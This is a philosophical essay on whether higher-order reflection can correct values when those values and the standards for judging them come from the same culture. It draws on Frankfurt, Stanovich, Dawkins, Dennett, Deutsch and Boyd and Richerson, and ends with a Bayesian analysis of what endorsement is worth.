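# Can reflection correct our values when its standards came from the same culture? The problem of parasitic ideas

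## Levels of desire, memes and the question they raise

A higher-order judgment is a judgment about one's own desires or values, such as the wish not to want something that one does want. People rely on such judgments whenever they try to change themselves. They decide that they would do better without a desire and then work on changing it. This makes sense only if their judgments are sounder than their desires, and there is reason to doubt that they always are. People take many of their desires, and many of their ideas about what is worth wanting, from the society around them, and some ideas spread widely while harming the people who hold them. Whether people can correct their values under those conditions is a question for both moral philosophy and the psychology of reasoning.

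In *Rationality and the Reflective Mind* (2011), the psychologist Keith Stanovich explains levels of desire through the example of a smoker named John. John prefers smoking to not smoking, which is a first-order preference because it concerns what he does. But he would prefer to prefer not smoking, which is a second-order preference because it concerns what he wants. These preferences conflict, and John can go a level further and ask which matters more to him. The passage appears in the forum post *Stanovich on CEV*. CEV stands for "coherent extrapolated volition", a proposal about what people would want after ideal reflection.

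The third level is easier to follow in symbols. Let S stand for smoking and N for not smoking, and read "A > B" as "John prefers A to B". His first-order preference is S > N. His second-order preference is (N > S) > (S > N), meaning he would rather have a non-smoker's preference than his own. At the third level he weighs the second-order preference against the first-order one. If he arrives at [(N > S) > (S > N)] > (S > N), he cares more about his wish to be rid of the craving than about the craving, and Stanovich describes the third-order judgment as ratifying the wish. If the order is reversed, the third-order judgment undermines the wish.

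Stanovich expects John to act differently in the two cases. Ratification adds to the pressure to change, so John may join a programme for quitting, see his doctor or stay out of smoky bars. In the other case, he still wishes he did not want to smoke, but too weakly to do much about it, and Stanovich suspects the wish may fade over time.

The philosopher Robert Nozick used the term "rational integration" for agreement between a person's first-order desires and her higher-order judgments. John lacks it as long as he smokes and wishes he did not want to. People experience this lack as estrangement from their own choices. Stanovich gives the examples of a diner who orders dessert an hour after swearing off sweets and a person who recoils from a disfigured face after a lifetime of commitment to including everyone. Someone at odds with herself also has less stable preferences and is more easily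 swayed by how a choice is presented. She is therefore more likely to violate the basic axioms of utility theory, such as the rule that whoever prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C. Stanovich writes that humans are often less rational than bees in the narrow sense of following these axioms.

John can reach integration, though, by losing either the craving or the wish to be rid of it. Stanovich counts the second outcome, too, as integration at all three levels. So integration doesn't show that a person's desires are good.

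### The wanton and the willing addict

Stanovich builds here on Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), which argues that persons differ from other creatures because they care which of their desires moves them to act. Frankfurt used the word "wanton" for a creature that does not care. On his account, all nonhuman animals with desires and all very young children are wantons, and adults may act wantonly more or less often. A wanton may reason at length about how to get what it wants, but it never considers whether the want is worth having.

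Frankfurt illustrates the difference with two drug addicts who have the same physical condition and always give in. One hates his addiction. He wants both to take the drug and to refrain, and he wants the desire to refrain to win, so each time he takes the drug he is defeated. The other may have the same two conflicting desires, but he has no preference about which prevails, so neither outcome is a victory or a defeat for him.

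A desire about a desire serves this purpose only if the person wants the desire in question to be the one she acts on. Frankfurt calls this a "second-order volition". A doctor who treats addicts might lack one even though he wants to feel the craving for a drug, because he wants only to understand his patients better and has no wish to take it. Wantons lack second-order volitions, though they may have second-order desires like the doctor's.

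Frankfurt also describes an addict who is delighted with his condition and would do whatever he could to restore the craving if it began to fade. He is not a wanton, because he cares very much which desire moves him. He is also fully rationally integrated. Frankfurt concludes that this man takes the drug freely and of his own free will, even though the craving would have moved him whether or not he approved of it.

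Frankfurt saw that his account let in cases like this. He grants in a footnote that a person may be "capricious and irresponsible" in forming second-order volitions, and he places no essential restriction on their basis, if they have one. He also allows that someone else may have produced the will that a person is glad to have. If another man deliberately made the willing addict an addict, both of them may be fully responsible for the drug-taking. These claims are defensible in a theory of freedom and responsibility, but they leave open whether the addict's approval is any guide to how he should live.

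### Memes and the infected judgment

The evolutionary biologist Richard Dawkins coined the word "meme" in 1976 as a cultural counterpart to "gene". A meme is an idea, norm, practice or other piece of culture that people copy from one another. A group of memes that spread together and support one another is a memeplex; religions and political ideologies are the usual examples. The person who carries a meme is its host (Dawkins and Stanovich say "vehicle"). A meme can spread without benefiting its host more easily than a gene can. A gene for sterility would die out, as the Times Higher Education review *Break the shackles of genes and memes and escape to utopia* observes, while a meme for martyrdom can spread because it does not need its host to live long enough to have children. A meme or memeplex is parasitic when it persists because people copy it, even though it harms its hosts. How much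 memetics can explain is disputed, but the worry about reflection requires only that some ideas last for reasons other than the good they do their hosts.

Stanovich had discussed both memes and desires in *The Robot's Rebellion* (2004), where the chapter on memes ends with a "Co-Adapted Meme Paradox" and the next chapter covers second-order desires. Susan Blackmore, who has also written a book on memes, summarizes his view in her review. She says that genes built human beings, memes then infected them, and both kinds of replicator have interests that compete with the person's. According to Metapsychology's review of the book, rationality therefore requires more than overruling one's impulses by reflecting on one's goals, because the goals may be bad for the person too.

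The later book goes further. Stanovich complains that most philosophers treat the highest desire in the series as the true self and judge the lower ones from there. He would privilege no level, and borrows the image of sailors who must repair their boat at sea while standing on planks that may themselves be rotten. He then raises the problem this report examines, that nothing in Frankfurt's notion of higher-order desires guarantees that the judgments themselves are not "infected by memes" that are "personally damaging".

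This short remark is slightly at odds with how Stanovich describes the mind elsewhere. In *Rationality, Bias, Politics, and AI*, a Beautiful Minds interview some twenty years after *The Robot's Rebellion*, he places the goals that people owe to their genes and memes in System 1, his name for the mind's automatic processes. Criticism belongs to System 2, whose defining feature is an ability he calls decoupling. A person who decouples keeps a model of how things might be separate from her view of how they are, so that she can change the model without confusing the two. John does this when he imagines having a non-smoker's preferences. Decoupling takes effort, and people who are able to do it are not necessarily motivated to use it on their own desires. Stanovich regards that motivation as a separate trait that some people have more of than others.

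Decoupling lets John imagine having different preferences, but to decide whether they are better than his present ones, he also needs a standard, meaning a test of whether a value or a judgment is a good one. Mental simulation can't provide that standard. He must have learned it, or worked it out from other things he learned. Memes are therefore not confined to System 1, and a bad one can do damage in the slow, careful thought John uses to criticise his values as well as in his habits.

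The usual examples make this hard to see because the reader already knows which side is right. Philosophy for Life's *Keith Stanovich and The Robot's Rebellion* compares the heroin addict who prefers not to prefer heroin to someone climbing a ladder, with Plato's ascent of desire in mind, and the addict's higher-level preference does look better. The same is true of the smoker, the diner and the person who recoils from a face. A different example is Anna, an overworked employee who wants to ask a colleague for help. Her family despised people who asked for help, and she wishes she did not want to ask. On reflection, she cares more about that wish than about the help. Her desires have the same three levels as John's when he ratifies his wish to stop wanting cigarettes, but it is much less clear that her higher-level preferences are better.

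### What exactly is in doubt

Reflection here means that a person assesses her values by higher-order judgment and revises them accordingly. She endorses a value if she still approves of it after reflecting. Her values and the standards she uses to assess them have a shared source if the same social environment supplied both. When they do, under what conditions does the verdict of her reflection give her good reason to keep or drop a value?

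People who argue about this often misunderstand each other because they have different tests in mind. One test is whether the judgment is truly the person's own. Frankfurt's unwilling addict passes, since by siding against his craving he makes his desire to abstain more truly his own. Other cases are harder to judge. A commenter under *Stanovich on CEV* asks how to tell a real second-order preference from the belief that "it is good to think that smoking is bad". John might sincerely report a wish to be free of cigarettes because respectable people report such wishes. The order of a desire also may not be what settles the matter. Knobe (2024), in *Second-Order Desires Are Not What Matters*, starts from Sandra, a heroin user who wishes she could stop craving the drug. Many people feel that the craving is no part of her true self. Knobe then reverses the case and reaches the conclusion in his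 title.

A judgment that represents a person's own view may still be wrong, so we also need to ask whether it is reliable, meaning whether judgments formed this way, in the conditions the person lives in, tend to pick out values that are good to have. Another commenter proposes testing this by asking whether smoking is actually bad, and whether people with a given set of preferences tend to do well in the world as it is. A reply correctly points out that "actually bad" and "do well" also depend on values, so no one can measure reliability from a value-free standpoint. But not every measure is equally doubtful. Stanovich's complaint was about memes that damage the person who holds them, and nearly everyone would count wrecked lungs as damage. A judgment can also go wrong by damaging other people, in which case the person who holds it may notice nothing.

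The remaining question is whether the person's reflection would detect an unreliable judgment. If she would have approved of the judgment whether or not it was sound, her approval is no evidence that it is sound, however carefully she reflected. This is a particular problem when the judgment and the standard she uses to check it came from the same source, because both may have the same fault.

Anna's case shows that the tests can give different results. She has thought about her wish not to want help, would defend it to anyone, and would think less of herself without it, so the wish counts as her own. But it is a poor guide. Her work is getting worse, she sleeps badly, and the colleagues who do ask for help are fine. She could find this out by looking at her work and her sleep. But if she judges each week by how much she got through alone, she will count her worst weeks among her best.

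If she moved to a firm that dismisses people who ask for help, the same judgment would serve her well, at least in keeping her job, and it would still be her own. But she would hold it just as confidently if the firm changed its ways, so she would be right without being able to tell when she was wrong. One of her colleagues says that he, too, wishes he were less inclined to ask, but he says it because the manager likes to hear it. The wish would be sound for someone at that firm, but he doesn't actually have it.

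## What makes a set of ideas parasitic

So far, a meme has counted as parasitic if it harms its hosts. Some writers instead define parasitic ideas by whether they resist evaluation, and others by how people come to copy them. These definitions often conflict, and four examples help to show where. The first is a chain letter that promises misfortune to anyone who doesn't pass it on. The second is a cult whose members die for it. The third is Ruth, a doctor who has given up sleep, money and most of her family life to run a remote clinic. The fourth is a physicist who accepts the theory of relativity.

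### Harm to the host

Dawkins (1991), in *Viruses of the Mind*, argues that a virus can thrive wherever something copies information accurately and follows the instructions in it, as cells do with DNA and computers do with programs. People do this less exactly, but children have to absorb a language and a culture within a few years and cannot easily keep out the harmful parts. Dennett (1990), in *Memes and the Exploitation of Imagination*, writes that there is "no necessary connection" between a meme's power to spread and what it contributes to our fitness, "by whatever standard we judge that". He still hopes that most memes spread because people value them.

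By this definition the chain letter is a mild parasite, since it wastes some of its readers' time and worries them without giving them anything in return. A cult can do its hosts far more harm, but that harm can also stop it from spreading. In Dawkins's example, Jim Jones, the leader of the Peoples Temple, persuaded more than 900 followers in Guyana to drink cyanide, and the sect died with them. An idea that leads people to their deaths lasts longer when others see them die. In a passage that Dennett quotes, Dawkins describes how one martyrdom inspires others to die for the cause, and how their deaths inspire still more people to do the same.

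The burden an idea places on its host may even help the idea spread. Dawkins takes up a suggestion by Helena Cronin, who compared hard religious doctrines to the peacock's tail. The tail impresses peahens because a weak bird could not sustain one, and believers may likewise gain prestige from a belief or sacrifice that others would find too hard. He recalls a television evangelist who told viewers that God really appreciates a donation only when it hurts.

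A vocation is harder to judge. Dawkins quotes the philosopher Anthony Kenny, who as a young Catholic priest leapt out of bed to say Mass and later remembered "days of fulfilment and tremulous happiness". Dawkins comments, "What a brilliantly successful virus!" Kenny left the priesthood because he could no longer accept what he saw as contradictions in Catholic belief. That is a reason to think his beliefs were false, but it doesn't show that they harmed him while he held them. Ruth's case raises the same difficulty without the theology. Judged by how many children she has raised, her vocation has been a disaster, but she would say it is the best thing that ever happened to her. Even the physicist may have given forty years to a theory at some cost to her marriage.

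Anyone who calls an idea harmful needs a standard for what is good for the host. Counting offspring would give an objective answer, but hardly anyone thinks contraception harms people because it leaves them with fewer children. Boudry and Hofhuis (2018), in *Parasites of the mind*, reject equating cultural parasites with biologically maladaptive culture. The host's own standard is also unreliable. A young man who has learned that death in a holy war is the quickest way to heaven counts his death as a gain. An outside observer can bring her own standard, but she learned it from a culture too. Dennett sees the difficulty, since he counts the concepts of good and truth among the memes that make up a mind. The standard used to call an idea parasitic may therefore be a bad meme itself.

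This circularity is worse when the suspect idea has changed what its host counts as harm, because harm is then a poor test. The young man and his critics disagree largely about a fact, whether he will go to heaven, and he would probably agree that dying for nothing is a loss. But Ruth and her critics could agree on every fact about her life, including her blood pressure, and still disagree about whether she is living badly, because her vocation gave her part of her idea of a good life.

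### Why side with the host?

Stanovich wants people to use their reason on behalf of the host, against both genes and memes. Blackmore agrees with him that there is no inner self in charge of the brain and no neutral standpoint for evaluating memes, but she asks why anyone should then side with the host or care about harm to it. Someone might think humans are a scourge and put the whole ecosystem first. Someone else might want human genes to last as long as possible, or value great science and literature above any living thing.

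Blackmore is right that facts about genes, memes and hosts don't settle whose interests we should serve. But hosts still have interests even if there is no inner self. A creature can be harmed if its life can go well or badly, and the people in Guyana suffered whether or not any of them had an inner self.

The objection works better against the rule that the host must always come first. Ruth puts her patients before herself, and some scientists put a theory before their health, but it would be odd to call them infected for that reason alone. A defender of Stanovich could reply that a person's interests include whatever she cares about, so Ruth serves her own interests when she serves her patients. But the same is true of the martyr, who cares about his cause. To distinguish Ruth from the martyr, the defender must say which concerns are worth having, which requires the standard that was in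 doubt.

### Ideas that resist evaluation

Stanovich later added a condition. In his book *What Intelligence Tests Miss*, as summarized in the forum post *A Taxonomy of Bias*, he uses "mindware" to mean the rules, knowledge and strategies people use to make decisions. He calls mindware contaminated if it both leads to maladaptive actions and resists critical evaluation. His examples include psychotherapists in the 1980s who believed they could recover repressed memories of abuse. If a patient came to think she had been abused, they took that as proof that she had, and nobody looked for independent evidence. Courts convicted several people as a result.

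An idea can resist evaluation in many ways. It may be impossible to falsify, or it may include the belief that blind faith is a virtue. Sometimes testing it would seem too risky. The post mentions groups practising female genital mutilation who believe that a baby will die if its head touches the clitoris during delivery, and few parents would test this belief.

Dennett had drawn up a similar list. It includes faith, since believers are discouraged from the kind of judgment that might lead them to give it up. It also includes conspiracy theories, whose believers can say that the conspirators are powerful enough to hide the evidence, and the warning in a chain letter. But Dennett lists tolerance and free speech too, presumably because people who accept them will not silence those who argue for them. He says that some of these ideas may be good and others bad. Resistance therefore doesn't prove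 that an idea is faulty, and Stanovich has reason to require harm as well, although that requirement brings back the circularity.

The chain letter's resistance is weak. The only way to test the warning is to break the chain, and a nervous reader may not want to. *Negatively-Biased Credulity and the Cultural Evolution of Beliefs* argues that people everywhere more readily believe information about hazards, which would explain why a threat works better than a promise here. Still, anyone who throws the letter away soon learns that nothing happens. Jones's followers had no such way to check his promise that they would meet again after death.

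Ruth resists evaluation too. She has learned to treat a wish to quit at three in the morning as tiredness, and she would not have lasted a year otherwise. Most long commitments, including marriage, depend on something like this. It is more useful to ask what she would still accept as a reason to change how she works. If she shrugs off bad nights but would cut her hours if she learned that she makes more mistakes when tired, her vocation is protected from moods but still open to evidence.

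Dawkins denies that science is a virus, because scientists judge a theory by rules that favour evidence, consistency and repeatability. Physicists judge relativity this way, but most people take it on trust. In *Comment on Boudry* (2018), Dennett remarks that people can pass on E=mc² with only the vaguest idea of what it means. A schoolboy may have examined relativity no more closely than his neighbour has examined the Trinity. The schoolboy's belief is better supported because other people have checked the theory, but nobody could discover that by studying him.

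This definition partly avoids the circularity. An observer doesn't have to decide what is good for a group's members before finding out whether the group punishes questions. The answer helps her judge how much weight to give the members' approval, but not whether what they approve of is bad. Dawkins warns that people with a mind virus probably won't know it and may vigorously deny it. But if she counts their denial as a symptom, nothing they say can show that they don't have one, and the theory of mind viruses becomes protected from contrary evidence in the same way as a conspiracy theory.

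### Copying through criticism

In *The Evolution of Culture*, the physicist David Deutsch (1994) argues that an idea, or meme, must get past two obstacles to survive. Its holder must behave in a way that gets it into someone else's mind, and the new holder must then act on it instead of on one of the many variants she can imagine. People discard most ideas at this second point, without trying them. Deutsch calls a meme rational if it survives because people criticise it and find it useful, and anti-rational if it survives by disabling its holders' ability to criticise it.

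Deutsch describes parents whose lies about sex left their children ashamed. Because of that shame, the children later told their own children the same lies. He also mentions parents who no longer believe in their religion but still send their children to religious lessons, because departing from custom feels hardest where children are involved.

Under this definition, an anti-rational meme doesn't have to be false or harmful, though Deutsch expects such memes to contain many falsehoods and do a lot of harm. A food taboo, for example, may protect people from a real danger. But those who obey it don't know the reason, so they can't improve on it. People who understand that a fruit is poisonous may discover that a small dose works as a medicine.

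The chain letter and the cult are both anti-rational, since they depend on fear or devotion strong enough to stop people thinking. Whether Ruth's case is also anti-rational depends on her training. Her teachers may have explained what the work was for and taken her doubts seriously, or they may have shamed every student who spoke of leaving. Her days at the clinic could look the same either way. Relativity can also spread in both ways, since physicists accept it after criticism, while a pupil may memorise it for fear of failing an exam. Deutsch distinguishes two types of meme, but the distinction fits particular acts of teaching and learning better than it fits ideas.

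Deutsch's definition comes closer than the others to escaping the circle because it doesn't require a list of what is good for people, though it does require a view of what counts as criticism. His argument that criticism favours true ideas also depends on critics having different and unpredictable purposes, as he says they do in a changing society. They will then like different false ideas, while a deep truth may be useful to them all. If the critics all learned the same standards, they may all like the same false idea. Anna's family, who despised people who asked for help, could have discussed that attitude over dinner, with nobody afraid to speak, and all approved of it.

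### Why memetics lost its standing

All three definitions can give the impression that ideas act independently of the people who hold them. Memetics took this literally, and most scientists who study culture have given it up. *Why Did Memetics Fail?* (Chvaja 2020) compares it with gene-culture coevolution, a rival theory that also began in the 1970s. The *Journal of Memetics* published only 41 original studies in eight years and closed for lack of good submissions. Its contributors could not agree on whether memes were in the brain or were things like pots, songs and written words, and no available test could settle the question. They also insisted that memes spread independently of their hosts' biological success, which made it hard to predict which memes would spread where.

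The rival theory began with mathematical models of when learning from others is beneficial, which produced testable predictions. In one set of experiments, participants imitated whoever had been more successful, and chose the more common strategy if everyone had done equally well. Chvaja judges a theory's success by how many scientists work with it, so his history explains why researchers left memetics but does not rule out parasitic ideas. The rival theory also allows for harmful cultural variants, but Chvaja objects that memeticists made them the centre of their theory on too little evidence.

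Gil-White (2008), in *Let the meme be (a meme)*, argues that culture can evolve by selection even though people almost never copy anything exactly. People change a story whenever they retell it, so memes are not replicators, meaning things that produce near-perfect copies of themselves. Dawkins had originally thought that evolution required replicators, and some critics concluded that culture cannot evolve by selection. Gil-White answers both with the example of tennis players who all try to copy Bob's excellent serve. If they copied it perfectly, nobody would ever serve better than Bob, and if their serves bore no resemblance to his, no improvement could build on another. But if everyone makes small mistakes in all directions, the average serve is still Bob's, and occasionally a mistake improves the serve and becomes the new model.

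He also argues that an idea's success depends on more than its content. People imitate those with prestige and adopt what is already common, so a fan of Bob's may buy leather trousers because Bob wears them. A harmful idea can spread in the same way, because someone with prestige held it. Many harmful ideas may therefore have neither threats nor ready-made excuses, which makes it harder to recognise parasitic ideas by these features.

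Some writers still defend a more limited use of the "meme's eye view", which means explaining an idea by what helps it spread. Boudry and Hofhuis try to explain how a piece of culture could develop purposes that conflict with those of the people who hold it, a challenge they name after the philosopher Ruth Millikan. They think some systems of false belief have done so, and they offer the witchcraft beliefs of early modern Europe as a test case. Other harmful customs fit this explanation poorly. *From Traditional Medicine to Witchcraft* argues that selfish memes could explain why useless remedies persist only if people preferred ineffective treatments to effective ones.

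### The price of learning from others

There is a simpler reason to expect harmful ideas, which doesn't require memes to have purposes. Boyd and Richerson argue in *Culture, Adaptation, and Innateness* that people can benefit from what others have learned only if they take most of it on trust. They ask the reader to imagine being left on an Arctic beach with driftwood and sealskins and having to build a kayak. Knowing roughly what a kayak looks like would not be enough, because the builder has to choose the shape of the frame, a way to join the parts, and which animal's skin to use and when to take it. A young Aleut can try one or two changes to his father's design, but after a few trips he can't be sure whether they helped, so he does better to copy his father and cousins. Many generations of small improvements have produced a boat that none of the builders could have designed alone.

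This case also shows a gap in Deutsch's distinction. The young Aleut can't fully explain the design he copies, but he trusts his relatives because their boats float, and nobody has had to damage his ability to think. Deutsch, however, holds that static societies transmit almost all their truths by anti-rational means.

A learner who accepts so much on trust will accept some mistakes too. Boyd and Richerson compare this with the sense of taste. Bitterness warns people off many poisons, but some poisons aren't bitter, and bitter acorns are good to eat after leaching. A sense that identified every compound correctly would take too much of the body's resources to maintain. Similarly, they argue that some change in human psychology could make people less credulous, but no change could remove the risk of accepting mistakes without also removing the benefits of culture.

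They make a theoretical argument and don't estimate how many harmful beliefs people actually hold. By "maladaptive" they mean bad for survival and reproduction, which is different from bad for the person. But their reasoning doesn't depend on that measure, because whatever makes an idea good, someone who can't test it has to rely on other people.

This applies to values even more than to boats. A person can test a new knot in an afternoon. Boyd and Richerson's examples of hard questions include whom to marry, how many husbands are best and how to divide one's devotion between work and family. The results of these choices take years to appear, and nobody can live the same life twice to compare them. People therefore have good reason to follow custom on such questions, but the same custom may also have taught them the standards they use to judge the results.

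The worry about reflection therefore requires only that people take values and standards from others without being able to test them, and that those others acquired them in the same way. It does not require that ideas be replicators or aim to exploit anyone. Anna's great-grandparents may have lived in a village where a favour could leave a family in debt to a neighbour for years, and their contempt for asking for help kept them independent. Each generation meant well in passing this contempt on, and Anna eventually learned it from her parents. It now harms her at the office. It has lasted because each generation copied the one before, which is enough to make it parasitic by any standard on which Anna is worse off.

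## The argument that a shared source makes reflection untrustworthy

A sceptic about reflection could build an argument on Stanovich's warning that memes may infect higher-order judgments. Call a value "sound" if it is good to have, by whatever measure of goodness is the right one. The argument then has three premises and a conclusion:

1. To correct a value, a person needs a standard by which to judge it.
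2. She got her standard from the environment that supplied the value.
3. Ideas survive in that environment because they spread, not because they are right.
4. So when a value meets her standard, that is no evidence that the value is sound.

If the argument works, Anna can examine her wish not to want help and approve of it without gaining any reason to think it is good. The same is true of John when he approves of his wish to stop wanting cigarettes, even though that wish is good. The argument doesn't imply that either wish is bad.

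### Where standards come from

People can lose a value without judging it, as a craving may fade with age. But calling such a change a correction means saying that the new state is better than the old one, which requires a standard. Metapsychology's review of *The Robot's Rebellion* shows how easily a standard goes unnoticed. The reviewer wants another piece of chocolate cake and asks whether he should want to want it. He writes that if he cares about his own interests, he should realise on reflection that he should not. He will realise this only if he already ranks his health above the pleasure of cake. Someone with the opposite ranking could reflect for just as long and still eat another piece.

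A person who only looks for conflicts among her values and removes them still relies on a standard, consistency. That standard is weak because John could meet it by dropping either the craving or the wish to be rid of it.

Dennett gives the best-known support for the claim that standards come from the environment. He calls the "independent" mind that struggles to keep out alien and dangerous memes a myth. On his account, a human mind comes into being when memes restructure a brain, which is why literate minds differ from illiterate ones and Chinese minds from French ones. By the time anyone is old enough to judge an idea, earlier ideas have already shaped how she judges. Dawkins ends *The Selfish Gene* by writing that humans alone can rebel against both their genes and their memes. Dennett replies that no "we" stands above both. He doesn't think people can fall back on biology either, and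 calls it foolish to side with one's genes.

Stanovich's own advice illustrates the point. In *Keith Stanovich* (2007), a radio interview on Point of Inquiry, he suggests that people adopt only desires that leave room for other desires later. He uses this test to explain why people worry about cults that make members break with their families, and about causes that draw the young away from their education. The test is sensible, but it suits a society that values keeping one's options open. A nun who takes permanent vows deliberately closes off most other lives, and she might say that a vow is worth little if she can leave it.

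Dennett's claim is still weaker than the sceptic's second premise. He gives reasons to think that culture supplies much of what people judge with, but the sceptic needs the standard to have come from the same environment as the value. That may be nearly true in an isolated village. But Anna's family taught her to despise asking for help, while she learned what good work looks like from her training and her first manager. Nobody had to teach her that exhaustion is unpleasant, although her family did teach her to be proud of it.

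A better version of the sceptic's premise is that the value and the standard fit each other. According to *Evolution and Memes*, Dawkins called memeplexes "co-adapted meme complexes", and a value and a standard can be co-adapted in this way. Suppose two families despise asking for help. One judges people by what they manage alone, and the other judges them by results. The second family will probably drop the contempt within a generation or two because it keeps producing bad results, but the first will keep it. Eventually, most families that still have the contempt will also have a standard that favours it, and they will approve of the contempt whether or not it is sound.

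Stanovich hopes that people can use some memes to criticise others. Blackmore writes in her review that this hope leads to "peculiar paradoxes". One danger is that the critical memes belong to the same memeplex as the memes they are meant to expose, so a person who used them would find nothing wrong.

### How much an endorsement is worth

Whether a person's approval of a value is evidence that the value is sound depends on how often she approves of sound values compared with unsound ones. In an invented example, people with the same standard hold 1,000 values, of which 700 are sound. On reflection, they endorse 90% of the sound values (630). If they endorse only 20% of the 300 unsound values (60), then 630 of the 690 endorsed values are sound. The chance that a value is sound is therefore 0.70 before reflection and 0.91 once they have endorsed it.

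With a worse standard, they might endorse 85% of the unsound values, or even 98%. The table shows what follows in each case.

| Unsound values endorsed | Chance that an endorsed value is sound | Chance that a rejected value is sound | Share of all values endorsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.91 | 0.23 | 69% |
| 85% | 0.71 | 0.61 | 88.5% |
| 98% | 0.68 | 0.92 | 92.4% |

Let p be the share of values that are sound, a the share of sound values that people endorse, and b the share of unsound values that they endorse. Then, by Bayes' theorem:

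chance that an endorsed value is sound = (p × a) / (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

For a rejected value, 1 − a replaces a and 1 − b replaces b. Endorsement makes a value more likely to be sound when a is greater than b, and less likely when a is less than b. The sceptic's conclusion that endorsement is no evidence at all is strictly true only when a and b are equal.

People who use the worst kind of standard would do better to keep the values they reject. This can happen if the standard favours harmful values in particular. For example, someone who distrusts whatever comes easily may approve of nearly every commitment that wears her out and discard a few that do her good. If she knew this, she could treat her disapproval as a reason to keep a commitment, but she would presumably stop using the standard instead.

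People with the worst standard endorse the largest share of their values, 92.4%. They would have the most of what Nozick called rational integration, and the least discomfort to make them reconsider. People with the best standard endorse 69% of their values, and would often feel at odds with themselves because they disapprove of the rest.

These figures don't depend on where the standard came from. A shared source matters only if it brings b close to a, and it doesn't have to. Suppose a teacher mistakenly tells a child that seven times eight is 54, but has also taught her that multiplication is repeated addition. The child adds up eight sevens and gets 56, so she has found the mistake using a method she learned from the person who made it. Dennett gives an example from taste, though he doesn't draw this conclusion from it. He caught himself humming "It Takes Two to Tango", which he considers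 no better than silence. The tune and his low opinion of it both came from the culture around him, and hearing the tune often enough to hum it had not made him like it.

Anna is in a similar position. Her family taught her to despise asking for help, but they also taught her to be ashamed of careless work, and by that standard she would not approve of refusing help. Few families are consistent enough to teach only standards by which their other mistakes seem acceptable.

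Anna's approval can still count in a value's favour even if she can't tell how good her standard is. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that she has the best standard in the table or the worst. She should then expect to endorse 59% of unsound values, midway between 20% and 98%, and her endorsement raises the chance that a value is sound from 0.70 to 0.78. She would have to be about 90% sure that she had the worst standard before her approval stopped counting in a value's favour. This calculation assumes that 70% of her values are sound whichever standard she has, which is generous, because an environment that gave her a bad standard has probably given her worse values as well.

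A shared source is a bigger problem when Anna wants a second opinion. With the best standard, two independent endorsements would raise the chance of soundness to 0.98. But if she applies the same standard to the same facts again, she will reach the same verdict, and the chance will stay at 0.91. The same is true if she asks a sister who learned to judge as she did. This is one reason checks from outside a person's upbringing are valuable.

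### Do people choose ideas better than chance?

The third premise is that ideas survive because they spread and not because they are right. This could mean that being right has no effect on whether an idea spreads, or only that an idea can spread without being right. *Gene and Meme* supports only the second, weaker reading, since it treats being beneficial as one of many ways in which a meme can survive. Beneficial memes would then have some advantage, and a larger share of the surviving memes should be beneficial than chance alone would produce.

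Dennett goes further and argues that humans would not have survived without "a better than chance habit of choosing the memes that help us". He compares this habit to an immune system that is neither foolproof nor hopeless, and says that the good memes are generally also the ones that spread well. Stanovich likewise grants in the Point of Inquiry interview that the vast majority of beliefs probably spread because they are useful in some way, and says he needs the concept of a meme only to leave room for the exceptions.

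This is enough to refute the strong reading for ideas that bear on survival. People who chose badly among ways of storing grain would starve. But a society can feed itself well for centuries while believing that some families are born to serve others. The need to survive also gives little protection against ideas that make their holders unhappy without killing them, or that harm only people who have no say. The habit Dennett describes therefore gives more reason to trust a culture's farming methods than its views on social rank.

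Dennett supports his optimism with a list of memes that he thinks almost everyone will agree are good. It includes cooperation, writing and education, and also arms reduction, returnable bottles and long weekends. His audience, a meeting of American aestheticians in 1989, may well have agreed with all of it, but a general or a factory owner might have rejected some of it. People who count the good ideas in their culture to test whether it selects good ideas are using standards they learned from that culture. The argument from survival avoids this problem because no one needs a theory of value to see that a population has not died out.

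Dennett also gives an example of an idea spreading for the wrong reason. In his lecture he quoted a passage, which he had already used in a 1975 article, in which Mozart supposedly says that he does not know where his melodies come from. Peter Kivy told him afterwards that the passage is a forgery. Dennett printed it again anyway because it suited his purpose so well, and admitted this in a footnote. People also reject good things for irrelevant reasons. Dennett thinks a march by Arthur Sullivan would be popular at weddings if listeners did not think of its title, "Behold the Lord High Executioner".

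How well people choose depends on who else is trying to influence the choice. Dennett describes an arms race in which advertisers keep looking for ways past the filters people use to decide what deserves attention. In the Beautiful Minds interview, Stanovich similarly distinguishes between benign and hostile environments for mental shortcuts. A benign environment contains useful cues and nobody who exploits those who rely on them. In a hostile one, the cues mislead, or other people arrange them for their own advantage. The distinction also applies to learning values. A child who copies a loving and competent aunt is using a shortcut in a benign environment. If she copies the most admired member of a cult, she is using the same shortcut, but her habit of choosing carefully whom to copy may work against her.

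Even where people do choose their values well, it doesn't follow that reflection adds anything. Suppose Anna accepted her values by asking whether they seemed admirable, and now reflects on them by asking the same question. Nearly all of them will pass, because she never accepted those that would have failed. She may have chosen very well, in which case most of her values are sound and she does well to keep them. But her reason for keeping them is that she chose well to begin with. Her later approval tells her almost nothing unless she has learned something since or has begun to ask a different question.

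### Learning where a conviction came from

Although people rarely know how often they endorse unsound values, they often know where they learned a conviction. Philosophers call a cause of a belief an irrelevant influence if it has no bearing on whether the belief is true. They disagree about what someone should do after discovering such an influence on their own beliefs.

G. A. Cohen, a political philosopher, gave the standard example in *If You're an Egalitarian, How Come You're So Rich?* (2000). As a graduate student at Oxford, he came to accept the distinction between analytic truths, which are true because of their meaning alone, and synthetic truths, which depend on how the world is. He could have gone to Harvard, where W. V. Quine had attacked the distinction and students generally rejected it, and he believed that he would then have rejected it too. He had arguments for his view, but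 the Harvard students also had arguments for theirs, and his choice of university had nothing to do with which arguments were better.

Roger White doubts that discovering the cause of a belief is enough by itself to undermine it. In *You Just Believe That Because…* (2010), he looks for other things that might undermine it, such as disagreement among capable people. Cohen already knew that good philosophers at Harvard thought he was wrong. If their disagreement should trouble him, it should do so whether or not he had nearly gone to Harvard himself.

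Katia Vavova argues in *Irrelevant Influences* (2018) that learning what influenced a belief should lower people's confidence in it to the extent that it gives them good independent reason to think they are mistaken, meaning a reason that doesn't rest on the belief itself. She distinguishes this test from a much more demanding one, which requires independent reason to think they are *not* mistaken. Hardly anyone could pass the demanding test for their deepest moral convictions. If they set all of those convictions aside, they would have no way to tell whether their upbringing had led them towards the moral truth or away from it, so they also couldn't show that it had misled them.

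Vavova's distinction shows a gap in the sceptic's argument. If ideas can spread whether or not they are right, people have no guarantee that their standards are good, but this doesn't give them a reason to think their standards are bad. In the example, not knowing whether a is greater than b is different from knowing that they are equal.

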